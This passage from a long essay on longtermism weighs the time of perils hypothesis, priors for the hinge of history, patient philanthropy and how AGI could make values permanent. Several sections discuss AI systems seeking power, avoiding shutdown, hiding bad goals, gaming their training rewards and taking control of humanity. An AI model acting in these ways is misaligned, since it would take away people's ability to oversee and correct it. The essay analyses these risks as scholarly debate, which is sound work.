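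In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall (2024) argues that some settlements could still escape. War across such distances would be difficult and usually pointless, just as Bolivia and Bhutan have little reason to fight. A dangerous message does harm only if someone receives it, and some settlers would leave Earth precisely to cut themselves off. Only a minority of settlements would have to survive for the future to be very large. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Mathers estimates at least a 25% chance that existential risk would fall below one in 100,000 per century after a few generations of expansion to other stars.

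One of the two main problems that commenters on Rendall's post saw was that a hostile AI wouldn't need the settlers to listen, because it could send a probe. Present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and a settlement there would be far more fragile than Earth. The other problem was that more settlements might mean more places where someone could invent a weapon that destroys them all. If each settlement had a one in 100,000 chance per century of producing such a weapon, a thousand of them would share a risk of about 1% per century.

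Rendall's argument therefore works best for settlements around distant stars, and it works only if no weapon can reach everyone. AGI would weaken Thorstad's objection about timing if it made such settlement possible within decades. It could also make weapons and probes faster.

### Advice, prediction and enforcement

AGI might reduce risk more directly. Superintelligent advisers could examine a technology before anyone built it and predict which experiments were dangerous. They could also design vaccines or verify a treaty that rival states couldn't trust each other to keep. If AI systems then enforced the treaty, they would deal with the problem the twenty countries face, because no country could save money by being careless. Since Thorstad set AI aside, his objections to the arguments from wealth, wisdom and settlement don't refute this one.

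AI enforcers may not be reliable enough to end the danger. Suppose they stop 999 out of every 1,000 attempts to destroy civilisation. To keep the annual risk at one in a million, serious attempts could occur only once every thousand years on average. The enforcers would therefore also have to deter attempts or keep dangerous materials out of reach, and do so for longer than any human institution has existed.

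Enforcement this strict creates another danger. One of Rendall's commenters suggested having independent AI systems watch every colony and destroy any dangerous technology, but admitted that this could become a tyranny. Dividing control among several powers would make that less likely, but they could then fight each other. Enforcement could reduce risk enormously only if whoever controlled it, whether people or AI systems, used it well and kept doing so.

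### Why the danger might continue

If more powerful technology means more danger, AGI would bring that danger sooner. Some inventions might be destructive in ways nobody has thought of. One speculative danger is vacuum collapse, a change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached, so that no planet would be far enough away to stay safe forever.

Surviving the transition wouldn't automatically end conflict either. If several states had AGI, each might fear that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, as nuclear powers have feared. Some of Rendall's commenters thought that attackers would always have the advantage. He replied that most scholars of war who find it useful to compare attack and defence believe that the balance tends to favour defence, and he thought this especially plausible over interstellar distances. But the evidence for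 that view comes from weapons that people already understand, so it can't rule out a future weapon that favours attack.

Stopping technological progress is also dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if a disaster returned the world to its condition in 1924, people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If this happened often enough, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe. For the same reason, if technology stayed at a level that carries any constant risk, a catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually. *longtermists should worry about ai not being developed*, a forum post, warns that a long pause in AI development could lead to such stagnation. A pause to make the transition to AGI safer can still be worthwhile, but a permanent halt would leave humanity exposed to that constant risk.

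### Doubts about the danger from AGI

All this concerns the second half of the hypothesis. The first half rests largely on the fear that AI systems will take control. In *Existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2025), Joe Carlsmith breaks the argument into six steps:

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
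3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in ways that have a high impact.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each step conditional on the previous ones, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives every step 70% gets about 12% overall, close to Ord's one in ten for AGI. Someone who gives every step 50% gets less than 2%. Modest disagreements about each step can therefore lead to very different views on whether AGI is the main existential risk.

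The third and fourth steps usually rest on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds roughly that agents with many different goals will seek power because it helps them achieve those goals. Thorstad (2026) challenges this support in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He accepts that power is useful but points out that useful things aren't always worth pursuing. He would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he cares about other things too. An agent might also seek some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument works only if AI systems want power on that scale and care too little about the harm.

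Developers have trained AI systems with bad goals. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, whereas language models understand morality well. He asked the chatbot GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. This shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan when someone described it, but it is much weaker evidence of how a more capable system would behave over months of independent work. Thorstad himself notes that a system with bad goals might have reason to hide them.

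Thorstad's criticism of the mathematical arguments is stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved that, in a simple model, an agent does best to keep its options open under most ways of rearranging the rewards. Shutdown leaves no options, so under most arrangements the agent does best to avoid it. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that the agent does best to go there under most arrangements. But any sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are nearly identical and treat it much like shutdown. Counting possible rewards is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will pursue, especially when its developers have trained it to pursue particular things.

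Carlsmith's argument can withstand this objection. Thorstad disputes the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek catastrophic amounts of power, but the fourth step requires only that some misaligned systems do so. If companies deploy many powerful systems, a rare failure might be enough, provided the system that fails can overcome both people and the other AI systems. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether developers make bad goals very rare and catch the exceptions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives an economic reason to worry that they won't. In its model, once the market for AGI is large enough, firms race to build it even though achieving it has negative expected value. Firms in that position may not wait until they have solved the problem.

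AI systems might also disempower people gradually, without any system seizing power. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes this among its scenarios, and Thorstad's arguments about power-seeking do little to rule it out.

Thorstad calls the singularity hypothesis the other leading argument for existential risk from AI. It holds that self-improving AI systems would quickly become far more intelligent than people. He challenges it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025). If he is right, developers would have more time to discover failures in weaker systems, which would make the transition to AGI less dangerous. But superintelligent advisers and enforcers would also arrive later, if at all. His challenge therefore weakens both halves of the time of perils hypothesis.

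Thorstad argues that if the danger from AI is overstated, work on poverty, global health and climate change becomes relatively more attractive. That is true for anyone whose longtermism depends on preventing AI takeover. Any further implications depend on whether AGI would still end the other dangers. If the transition to AGI carried a risk of only 0.1% and would end them, then on Ord's figures no ten-year delay could be worthwhile, and longtermists should want AGI sooner. If AGI were harmless but didn't end the other dangers, they would continue in every century, as in the simple model, and making this century safer would lose its astronomical value.

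## Could a later time matter more than ours?

If the AGI transition is the only dangerous period, longtermists should hurry, because the chance to make it safer won't come again. Longtermism alone gives no reason to hurry, since someone who cares about the next million years loses almost none of that time by starting two centuries late, and could meanwhile save money, learn more and recruit others. MacAskill argues that longtermists should therefore save their resources by default, and spend them now only if the present offers unusually good opportunities.

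He first made this case in a forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). Many longtermists he knew seemed to give the hinge of history hypothesis a chance of more than 30%, which puzzled him, because longtermism doesn't require the hypothesis to be true. When the stakes are high enough, even a small chance of living at the hinge could make long-term work the best option. People living at a fairly influential time may also be able to make some lasting improvements, and those who can achieve nothing lasting today can still save for others who will.

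### What makes a time influential

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by the expected good that a unit of resources can do then if it is spent on direct work rather than invested. If you could give a sum to a longtermist in one of two periods, and they had to spend it on direct work, you would choose the more influential period.

A time's influence is how much one more person or dollar could do then, not how much happened. The twentieth century may have mattered more than the seventeenth, but about a fifth as many people lived in the seventeenth, so each of them might have had more influence. Influence also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer whose choices could have redirected all later history, but who had no way of knowing it, lived at a time MacAskill calls pivotal but not influential.

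On this measure, the hinge hypothesis is the claim that we are among the most influential people, say the top million, of the astronomical number who will ever live.

### The argument from priors

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. MacAskill bases his prior on the Self-Sampling Assumption, which Bostrom named and which tells people to reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. Similarly, Scots who know nothing about their own sense of humour should put their chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland at 100 in 5.4 million. If 100 trillion people are still to come, a person's chance of being among the million most influential people ever is one in 100 million. If humanity settles a thousandth of the galaxy's stars, the chance falls to about one in a million trillion, roughly the chance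 of dealing three royal flushes in a row.

People rightly believe many things with tiny priors. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, yet we believe it when we see it dealt. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks we should be similarly suspicious of an argument that we live at the most important moment ever. People have made this claim about their own times before. Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages".

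A Bayes factor measures how many times more likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Raising a claim's probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about ten million. According to MacAskill, a randomised trial with a barely statistically significant result provides a factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. He doubts that the arguments for the time of perils and for value lock-in come anywhere near ten million, because they are informal and concern events that haven't happened. In 2019 he put his credence in the hinge hypothesis between 0.1% and 1%, and called those figures very unstable.

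### Ten centuries or ten million

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill tests a different claim from the one defenders of the hypothesis make. MacAskill's version includes the claim that an astronomical number of people will live. If we knew that version was true, we would know that humanity survives, so preventing extinction this century would not be urgent. Parfit, by contrast, thought these centuries were decisive because humanity's survival was in doubt.

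Mogensen suggests requiring only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical. The prior then changes enormously. Suppose the number of centuries still to come, N, is equally likely to be 10 or 10 million. The expected number is about five million, so it is tempting to give our century a one in five million chance of being the most influential, or 0.00002%. But the Self-Sampling Assumption gives our century a one in ten chance if the future is short and a one in ten million chance if it is long. The average of those is about 5%:

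E(1/N) = ½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1/10,000,000 ≈ 5%

1/E(N) ≈ 1/5,000,005 ≈ 0.00002%

The correct figure is 250,000 times as large as the intuitive one. MacAskill made the intuitive mistake in a 2019 post, where he multiplied a trillion years by a 0.01% chance of lasting that long, got an expected million centuries, and set the prior at one in a million. He corrected this in March 2020.

His correction also provides an answer to Mogensen. Nearly all of the 5% comes from the possibility that the future is short. The chance that our century is the most influential and has ten million centuries ahead of it is only 0.000005%. Yet believers in a time of perils think that combination is quite likely, provided we act wisely. Someone who gives the hinge hypothesis a 10% probability, and humanity an even chance of surviving the perils, gives the combination a 5% probability, which is a million times its prior.

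The short futures still matter because some of them could have been long. If a preventable catastrophe ends humanity within ten centuries, people in at least one of those centuries had a chance to prevent it and so to gain the ten million centuries that were lost. The prior probability that this chance falls in our own century isn't astronomically small, so priors can't rule out a decisive danger soon. They count much more heavily against the hope that we will face the decisive danger, survive it and have an immense future.

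Early lock-in weakens the argument even for long futures. In a comment on the 2019 post, Ord points out that extinction or a lock-in of values can prevent later events of the same kind. After a complete lock-in, billions of people may live in every century without any of them being able to change much. The most influential century must then come no later than the lock-in, however long the future lasts. Suppose a long future has a one in ten chance of complete lock-in within the next ten centuries, that the lock-in is equally likely to happen in each of the ten, and that the century in which it happens is always the most influential. Our century then has at least a 1% chance of being the most influential in a long future, and the prior for the combination rises from 0.000005% to 0.5%.

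Ord also proposes his own prior. If the chance of such an event in each period is constant but unknown, then after n periods without one, the chance of one in the next period is about 1/n or 1/2n, depending on the assumptions. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a chance of one in 2,000 or one in 4,000. Ord prefers to count lives rather than years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the chance becomes 5% or 2.5%.

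MacAskill replies that the same rule would make the first person who ever lived 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. The answer also depends on whether the count starts with our species, with the first mammals or with the computer. Ord says he would use the rule only where an early event rules out later ones or where nobody knows how many people will follow, not for ordinary superlatives when the total population is known. He also concedes that, on the simplest form of his rule, humanity had only a one in 2,001 chance of getting this far without such an event.

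Neither prior deserves much trust. Ord's would have led people to expect a lock-in long ago, and MacAskill's makes a lock-in next century almost impossible to believe in, whatever the evidence about technology. But Ord's basic point about early lock-in doesn't depend on his formula. The probability of an early lock-in depends on what AGI and other technologies can do, and we can't learn that by counting future people.

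The numbers are also much less extreme when deciding what to do with money. MacAskill accepts that only times to which we can pass resources matter for that decision, perhaps the next thousand years. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, a response on the forum, gives an example in which donors should spend during one 20-year period in those thousand years, so the prior that the period is now is one in 50. That is a reason for doubt, but ordinary evidence could overcome it.

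MacAskill argues that the best reasons for thinking our time is special apply equally to the next few centuries. The strongest reason is fast growth. Today's rate can't continue indefinitely, and people who live while it lasts may be more likely to encounter a decisive technology. But fast growth could last well beyond our lifetimes, and a donor in 2200 might have opportunities as good as ours.

### Would later people spend it better?

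MacAskill's other argument is historical. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of piles of straw. They accepted slavery and torture, and could have done nothing about an asteroid. MacAskill would want that person to pass their money on to us rather than try to improve the far future themselves. He thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of someone in 1970, before scientists had developed the idea of nuclear winter or philosophers had seriously studied the ethics of creating people. We still have large gaps in our knowledge, such as how to weigh tiny probabilities of vast benefits and how well civilisation would recover from a disaster. If knowledge keeps growing, later people should be able to do more good than we can with the same resources.

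Mogensen finds MacAskill's claim that influence has risen surprising, because earlier people can shape later ones and not the reverse. MacAskill can make the claim only because he leaves out what people achieve by investing, but he doesn't define investing clearly. It includes saving money and spending time to increase the number of impartial altruists. Shaping a society's values through religious institutions seems to count as direct work, although it can also take effect through later believers. MacAskill couldn't count everything done for a distant benefit as investment, because that would include all longtermist work and leave nothing to compare it with.

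It is also unclear whose beliefs determine expected good. MacAskill says ours, but past people's ignorance limits their influence only if we consider what they would have chosen. Mogensen proposes fixing this by asking what past people would have done if they had tried to do the most good, then judging the results by our own beliefs.

His most damaging criticism still applies after that repair. A donor today has to compare spending with saving, but MacAskill uses history to compare spending today with spending in the past. Suppose a sum spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 100 units today, and that at each date investing the sum would do as much good as spending it. Influence has risen a hundredfold, but today's donor still has no reason to prefer saving.

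Carl Shulman, who also commented on the 2019 post, doubts that earlier longtermists would have been so helpless. Alan Turing and other pioneers of computing discussed the possibility of AGI, and people feared engineered plagues in the early twentieth century. He adds that early work can be worth much more per person than later work. For example, founding the field of AI safety did more good per person than expanding it by 1% does now. Donors who wait can draw on more knowledge, but other people may have used up the best opportunities by then.

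Growing knowledge is still a good reason to wait, as long as later people share roughly our values and remain free to use what they learn. *Some initial thoughts* questions whether they will share our values. Past values may look worse the further back we go simply because they differ more from ours. If values drift rather than improve, money left for 2200 may go to people whose aims we would reject.

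### Patient philanthropy

The economist Philip Trammell developed patient philanthropy, a practical proposal to invest money now and give it away much later. According to 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, $1,000 invested at 5% a year grows to $17 million in 200 years. The world will be richer by then, so this figure exaggerates the gain in influence. But if the return exceeds world economic growth by one percentage point, the fund's share of the economy still grows sevenfold over that period.

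Patient donors may do more good by investing now and giving later, because most investors are impatient. *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, whose title refers to the rate of pure time preference, gives an example in which the interest rate is 7% and investors value their welfare next year 2% less only because it comes later. These investors are indifferent between spending and saving when the cost of producing welfare rises by 5% a year. A donor who cares equally about both years can therefore do about 2% more good by waiting a year. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) studies funders who differ in patience but pay for the same public good. In various circumstances, the patient funders invest everything they have for long periods.

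Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, has tried this on a small scale. *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* describes a fund that started with $1 million and is meant to safeguard and improve the long-term future.

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* objects that the recipients could invest the money themselves. If a donor gave $10 billion to poor people now and they invested it at 7%, they would have $8.68 trillion by 2126. If they would rather spend it sooner, the donor needs a reason to overrule them. This is a good objection to delaying gifts to people alive today, but it is much weaker when the intended beneficiaries haven't been born and so can't invest.

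### What a near AGI does to the savings

The case for patience assumes a long time for returns to compound. If donors must spend before an AGI transition that is ten years away, most of the gain disappears:

| Wait | Annual return | Money multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 5% | 17,000 |
| 20 years | 5% | 2.7 |
| 10 years | 5% | 1.6 |
| 10 years | 50% | 58 |

Leaving aside the risk of losing the money, a donor should spend now if the good a dollar does today, divided by the good a dollar would do later, exceeds the multiple in the last column. To justify spending now instead of waiting 200 years, our time would have to be 17,000 times as influential as the later one. If the wait is ten years at ordinary returns, 1.6 times is enough.

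The last row shows why AGI could also favour saving. MacAskill takes seriously the possibility that AI will make the economy grow by 50% a year or more, and returns on capital might rise to match. But if everyone's capital multiplies by 58, a donor who earns the average return keeps the same share of the world's wealth. The larger sum would buy far more medicine or research, but no extra influence over anything that depends on relative wealth, such as an auction of star systems.

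Money may also lose its influence after the transition. An AI that had taken control would have no obvious reason to honour a foundation's bank balance, and a government might seize the money. Even if the account survived, the decisions it was meant to influence might already be final. If there is a 90% chance that money has no long-run influence after the transition, the multiple of 58 falls to 5.8 in expectation, which could still justify waiting. If the chance is 99%, it falls to 0.58, and spending the money at once would be better. It is therefore much safer to save money until the transition than to hold it through the transition, though money spent at the last moment can't train researchers who need years to learn their field.

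The money expected from other donors is a separate reason to give soon. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and donors from Anthropic may hold about $400 billion in philanthropic assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would release $40 billion, although the value of the two companies could change greatly. *We need unhobbled donors* advises smaller donors to give quickly, before this money arrives, and start neglected projects that the largest funders won't. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces a new fund that will make fast, early grants to build up the field, while the Long-Term Future Fund closes. If others will soon fund the obvious projects, a dollar does more good now than later, even if the hinge hypothesis is false and AGI settles nothing permanently.

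### MacAskill's change of priorities

MacAskill now works on preparing for AGI. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said, "I've really changed my view on AI timelines." He took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. In his sceptical article, he had relied on what forecasters call the outside view, which means starting from how unusual a claim is and assuming that broad trends will continue. He had since informally compared predictions made this way with those of people who reason from the details of a particular case. He thought the detailed reasoning had done better on the spread of COVID-19, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and progress in AI.

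He also pointed to better evidence. AI models were doing fairly well on tests of machine learning research, and researchers had documented fast growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Spending on AI was rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. For that reason, he said, "the next five or 10 years really are a special time".

The two positions are compatible in practice. In 2019 he thought that even a 0.1% credence in the hinge hypothesis might justify putting significant resources into the work that would be best if it were true. Deciding when to act also requires much less evidence than accepting the full hypothesis. Starting from the one in 50 prior, a Bayes factor of 49 is enough to reach even odds, far less than the ten million he asked for in the chapter. One could reasonably think that recent progress in AI provides that much evidence.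 He can still believe that people with AI advisers will know far more than we do, and he says many problems can wait for them.

His view of method has changed more. The chapter argued that we have no reason to trust our reasoning about which events matter in the long run, but he now trusts a style of reasoning because of its record. He admits that he kept that record informally and wishes he hadn't. He also says that superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at forecasting, don't share many of his views. Success with vaccines and solar panels is some reason to believe the same people when they expect AGI soon. But events settled each of his examples within a few years, so none of them tested anyone's ability to tell what will last for a million years.

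## What besides survival could be settled for good when AGI arrives?

Many longtermists accept that the effects of almost everything people do, except causing or preventing extinction, fade over time. They conclude that we should try to prevent extinction and leave the quality of the future to the people who will live in it.

In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that things other than survival can have effects that last as long. He counts an effect only if it could easily have gone otherwise, lasts about as long as civilisation does, and predictably changes how good the future will be. A rule about which side of the road to drive on could meet the first two conditions but not the third.

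MacAskill estimates that the expected variance of the future's value will fall by about a third this century. If only two futures were possible, one excellent and one worthless, and they looked equally likely today, this would be like learning enough by 2100 to be 79% confident about which one will happen. Most of the uncertainty would remain. The essay cites a forecast of a 90% chance that AGI arrives by 2100, so even if the whole reduction comes from worlds with AGI, the average reduction in those worlds is only about 37%. Those worlds could still be a mixture of some where everything becomes final and others where nothing does. But the belief that AGI will settle most of the far future is a stronger claim than his estimate.

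### Is extinction a special case?

MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a technological civilisation. It would have hundreds of millions of years to do so before Earth became uninhabitable. If no species did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe.

Suppose that if humans went extinct, another species would replace us half the time, and aliens would arrive in half of the remaining cases. Our region would then stay empty only a quarter of the time. If we have no idea whether the newcomers would do better or worse than us, preventing human extinction is worth 75% less (Forethought's example figure) than if the region would otherwise always stay empty. If the newcomers' civilisations would be more than a third better than ours on average, preventing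 extinction would make the far future worse. So even someone who works only on preventing extinction needs a view on how good those civilisations would be compared with ours.

The discount assumes that humans, if they survived, would keep the region for themselves. In the main example of Thorstad's model, humanity lasts about a million years after the danger ends. Another intelligent species might take far longer than that to evolve, and would then find Earth empty whether or not we had survived this century. In that case, saving humanity would add about a million years of civilisation without displacing anyone. The full discount therefore applies only if humanity could last hundreds of millions of years, but many longtermists see most of the value in those futures.

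AI takeover fits even less well with the view that only extinction matters. An AI that disempowered or killed everyone would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. Preventing takeover therefore changes who runs the future, and it improves the future only if people would run it better. Most readers will think they would, but anyone who makes that judgement can't also say that the quality of distant futures is completely unpredictable. MacAskill asks why we should be able to compare human rule with AI rule but not American dominance with Chinese dominance.

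One possible answer is that human societies resemble each other far more than they resemble anything an AI would build, so only the difference between human and AI control is large enough to see. MacAskill replies that futures under human direction probably also vary enormously in value. That may be true, but we can't always tell in advance which future would be better, even when the difference is large. We may be confident that a civilisation run by an AI with no interest in anyone's welfare would be bad, and still have little idea which of two human governments would lead to a better future.

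### How a choice could become permanent

Rulers who wanted their arrangements to last forever have failed because they died, their heirs disagreed with them, something unexpected happened, or a rival defeated them. Forethought's mechanisms are ways technology after AGI could remove each of these causes.

The most important mechanism is an institution that AGI runs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that pursue them for millions or even trillions of years. Forethought describes how a dominant power could do this with a constitution:

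1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it.
2. It gives this AGI the means of enforcement, for example by making every military and police robot obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original AGI to check that the working versions, which learn as they go, still have the same goals.

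The last step would be like asking the drafters what they meant, centuries after their deaths. A single country could do the same within its borders, and the arrangement would last if the country kept its share of world power. Two rivals could also bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify that the other's military AI systems would uphold the treaty. They might want to because a reliable treaty would spare them a war.

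Longer lives would preserve values more directly. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with duplicates. That regime would be less stable than it looks, because each duplicate would share Stalin's wish to rule and might think he was the one who should. A ruler would do better to design subordinates who wanted only to serve.

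The ability to design new beings would make it possible to settle political power and moral views for good. Most beings born after AGI will probably be AI systems, and their makers will choose what those systems want. A dictator could then rule without spies or prisons, because the population would sincerely approve. Even without a dictator, parents and companies making their own choices might give every new mind the moral opinions of the day. If moral progress depends partly on young people who haven't yet absorbed their elders' views, it could stop without anyone intending it.

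People may also learn to edit their own beliefs and desires. A zealot could make himself unable to doubt his religion, and a party member could prove his loyalty by making it irreversible. Ordinary social pressure might lead many others to do something similar. Some desires would last because the people who had them would not want to remove them, such as a wish to obey a particular teacher and to keep having that wish.

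Other developments would remove surprises. New inventions have often overturned old orders, but a civilisation at technological maturity would have discovered nearly everything it could, so it would no longer face this threat. Better forecasting would help leaders avoid mistakes, and better engineering would protect them from droughts and disease.

Rivals would matter less if one country or group held most of the world's power, or if defence became so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone else. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, because attackers eventually found ways to overcome them. At technological maturity, there might be no new methods of attack left to discover. The first owners of star systems might then keep them indefinitely, and later trade would still depend on what each party owned at the start. Allocating star systems first come,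 first served would favour whoever was strongest when settlement began, while auctioning them would favour whoever was richest.

That moment could come soon after AGI. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output could launch small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of the essay, MacAskill estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will begin within ten years.

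### From temporary power to permanent power

A government wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. If it could make itself very likely to stay in power for 10 years, it could use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

If each term lasts twice as long as the previous one, a government needs to survive only 17 terms to rule for more than a million years. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each term, it has about a one in six chance of getting that far. If its chance of failure starts at 10% and halves with each term, it has about an 81% chance of never losing power. These odds depend on the risk per decade falling over time. A government that faced the same risk in every decade would almost certainly fall within a few centuries, as governments have so far.

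The decisive moment could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. Forethought suggests that even the founders of the United States may have had an extremely lasting effect, if their country wins the race to superintelligence and AGI then enforces a version of their ideas. Because the founders couldn't have foreseen this, 1787 would count as pivotal but not influential by the standard MacAskill used in his earlier work on the hinge of history.

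People in power would also have strong motives to entrench it. An intelligence explosion might put biological weapons within many people's reach, which would give governments a good reason to build surveillance systems. Leaders who expected to live indefinitely would have a personal interest in keeping their position. Even well-meaning leaders might think it reckless to leave open the possibility of a future fascist takeover.

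Holden Karnofsky adds in *Weak point in “most important century”* that an open society can close itself at any time but may never reopen once it has. If it had just a 1% chance per century of locking itself in, it would have less than a 1% chance of still being open after 500 centuries. This makes lock-in likely eventually, but it doesn't show that lock-in will happen soon unless AGI greatly raises the annual chance or makes history run faster, as Karnofsky thinks it could if digital people thought much faster than we do.

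### What could undo it?

Copying errors are the easiest problem to solve. Suppose a government keeps 11 copies of its AGI, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption every year, and an annual check restores all of them to the majority version. The check would fail only if at least six copies were corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about one in 2.3 billion in any given year, or roughly one in 2,300 over a million years. Karnofsky relies on this kind of error correction when he argues that digital societies could be stable for billions of years.

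The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a flaw in the original would be in all of them, and the check would preserve it. Questions would also arise that the drafters of a constitution never considered, such as whether a citizen who makes a thousand copies of herself gets a thousand votes. The original AGI could answer them, but it would apply its own habits of interpretation. An accident of training might then lock in a future that nobody chose.

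The economist Robin Hanson argues that stable values don't follow from immortality in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Cities, clubs and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change. People change their minds within a lifetime, and old software stops working even though anyone can copy it exactly. Bacteria, which biologists until recently thought were immortal, still compete fiercely. Hanson concludes that lock-in requires one power to both keep its values fixed and take over the world, and he doubts that any AI will get far enough ahead of its rivals to do so.

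MacAskill's later essay answers some of this. A city can't consult its original inhabitants or restore their opinions, but an AGI-run institution could do both. Software usually fails because the machines and programs around it change, and they would change less at technological maturity. But technology would change faster in the years right after AGI than in any other period in history, and an institution would have to keep its values through those years to reach the more stable period.

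Leaders may also change their minds. A dictator could decide to give up power or spend centuries reconsidering what is good. Forethought accepts this, and counts a society as locked in even if its rulers could change course, as long as they almost certainly won't. That standard is hard to meet over long periods. Rulers with even a one in 10,000 chance of abandoning their plan each year would probably do so within 7,000 years. Permanent rule would therefore require rulers who had edited their own desires or handed the decision to a machine.

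Competition between societies is the hardest source of change to remove. A reader of Forethought's summary asked why immortal rulers with conflicting values wouldn't keep fighting and so remain subject to natural selection. Karnofsky also thinks technology is less likely to end competition than any other source of change. He says it might do so if the first country to automate research gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, if the great powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if defence proved easier than attack.

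Even if competition never ended, its results might be predictable. The galaxy could fill with whichever beings worked hardest and grabbed the most, regardless of what anyone had wanted. Karnofsky therefore distinguishes futures that governments lock in, futures that competition determines, and futures that stay truly open. He argues that if this century decides which of these we get, it matters enormously, even if the future stays open. That claim is hard to test, because almost any outcome would confirm it. He calls lock-in one of the less developed parts of his argument, and says most of the argument would hold without it, since this century would still be humanity's last chance to shape the move to a world that people no longer run.

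Hanson adds that alien civilisations will probably reach us in about a billion years, so nothing on Earth can last forever. For most purposes, though, something that lasts a billion years can be treated as permanent.

History is weaker evidence than one might expect for or against the possibility of settling values permanently. Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass. Attempts at permanence are typically reversed like this, but Mary's failed largely because she died, and AGI might remove death as a cause of failure. Forethought also cites Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. The permanent loss of some values is therefore easier to believe in than the permanent victory of any,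 since attempts to destroy a belief have sometimes succeeded for good and attempts to preserve one unchanged have not.

### Would anyone know which way to push?

The third condition is the hardest to meet. A fall in variance shows only that something will become final. If we couldn't tell which outcome was better, we would have no reason to act, even if an event settled the whole future.

Concentrated power meets the condition best. Forethought argues that people who fight their way to global dictatorship are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A dictator might torture enemies for amusement, and would never have to listen to an opposing argument. People with different moral views would also lose the chance to bargain with each other. These are good reasons to expect a future shaped by a dictator to be worse than one shaped by many people. It is much harder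 to say whether immortality or a treaty between two AI powers would improve the far future, because that depends largely on who becomes immortal and what the treaty contains.

Even when the direction is clear, contributing to a permanent outcome may have only a temporary effect. Vasco Grilo makes this objection in a comment on Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* Suppose the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens lasts forever. Without one campaigner's donation, an equally permanent ban would probably have come a few years later. Grilo estimates that advocacy brings such a ban forward by three to ten years, so the donation helps hens only for that long.

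His objection is right as long as the later ban remains possible, but a lock-in could rule it out. If a donation brings a ban forward by five years, and a lock-in is equally likely to come in any of the next 50, there is a one in ten chance that it comes during the five years when the ban exists only because of the donation. But the lock-in must also preserve the ban. If only one in a hundred lock-ins would, the chance of a permanent effect falls to one in 1,000. That is far smaller than the phrase "locked in forever" suggests, though it could still matter if the stakes were astronomical.

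### Quality against survival

If some choices about the quality of the future last, longtermists have to compare work on those choices with work on survival. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) approximates the expected value of the future as S × F. S is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. F is the average value of the future if we avoid one, as a share of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve.

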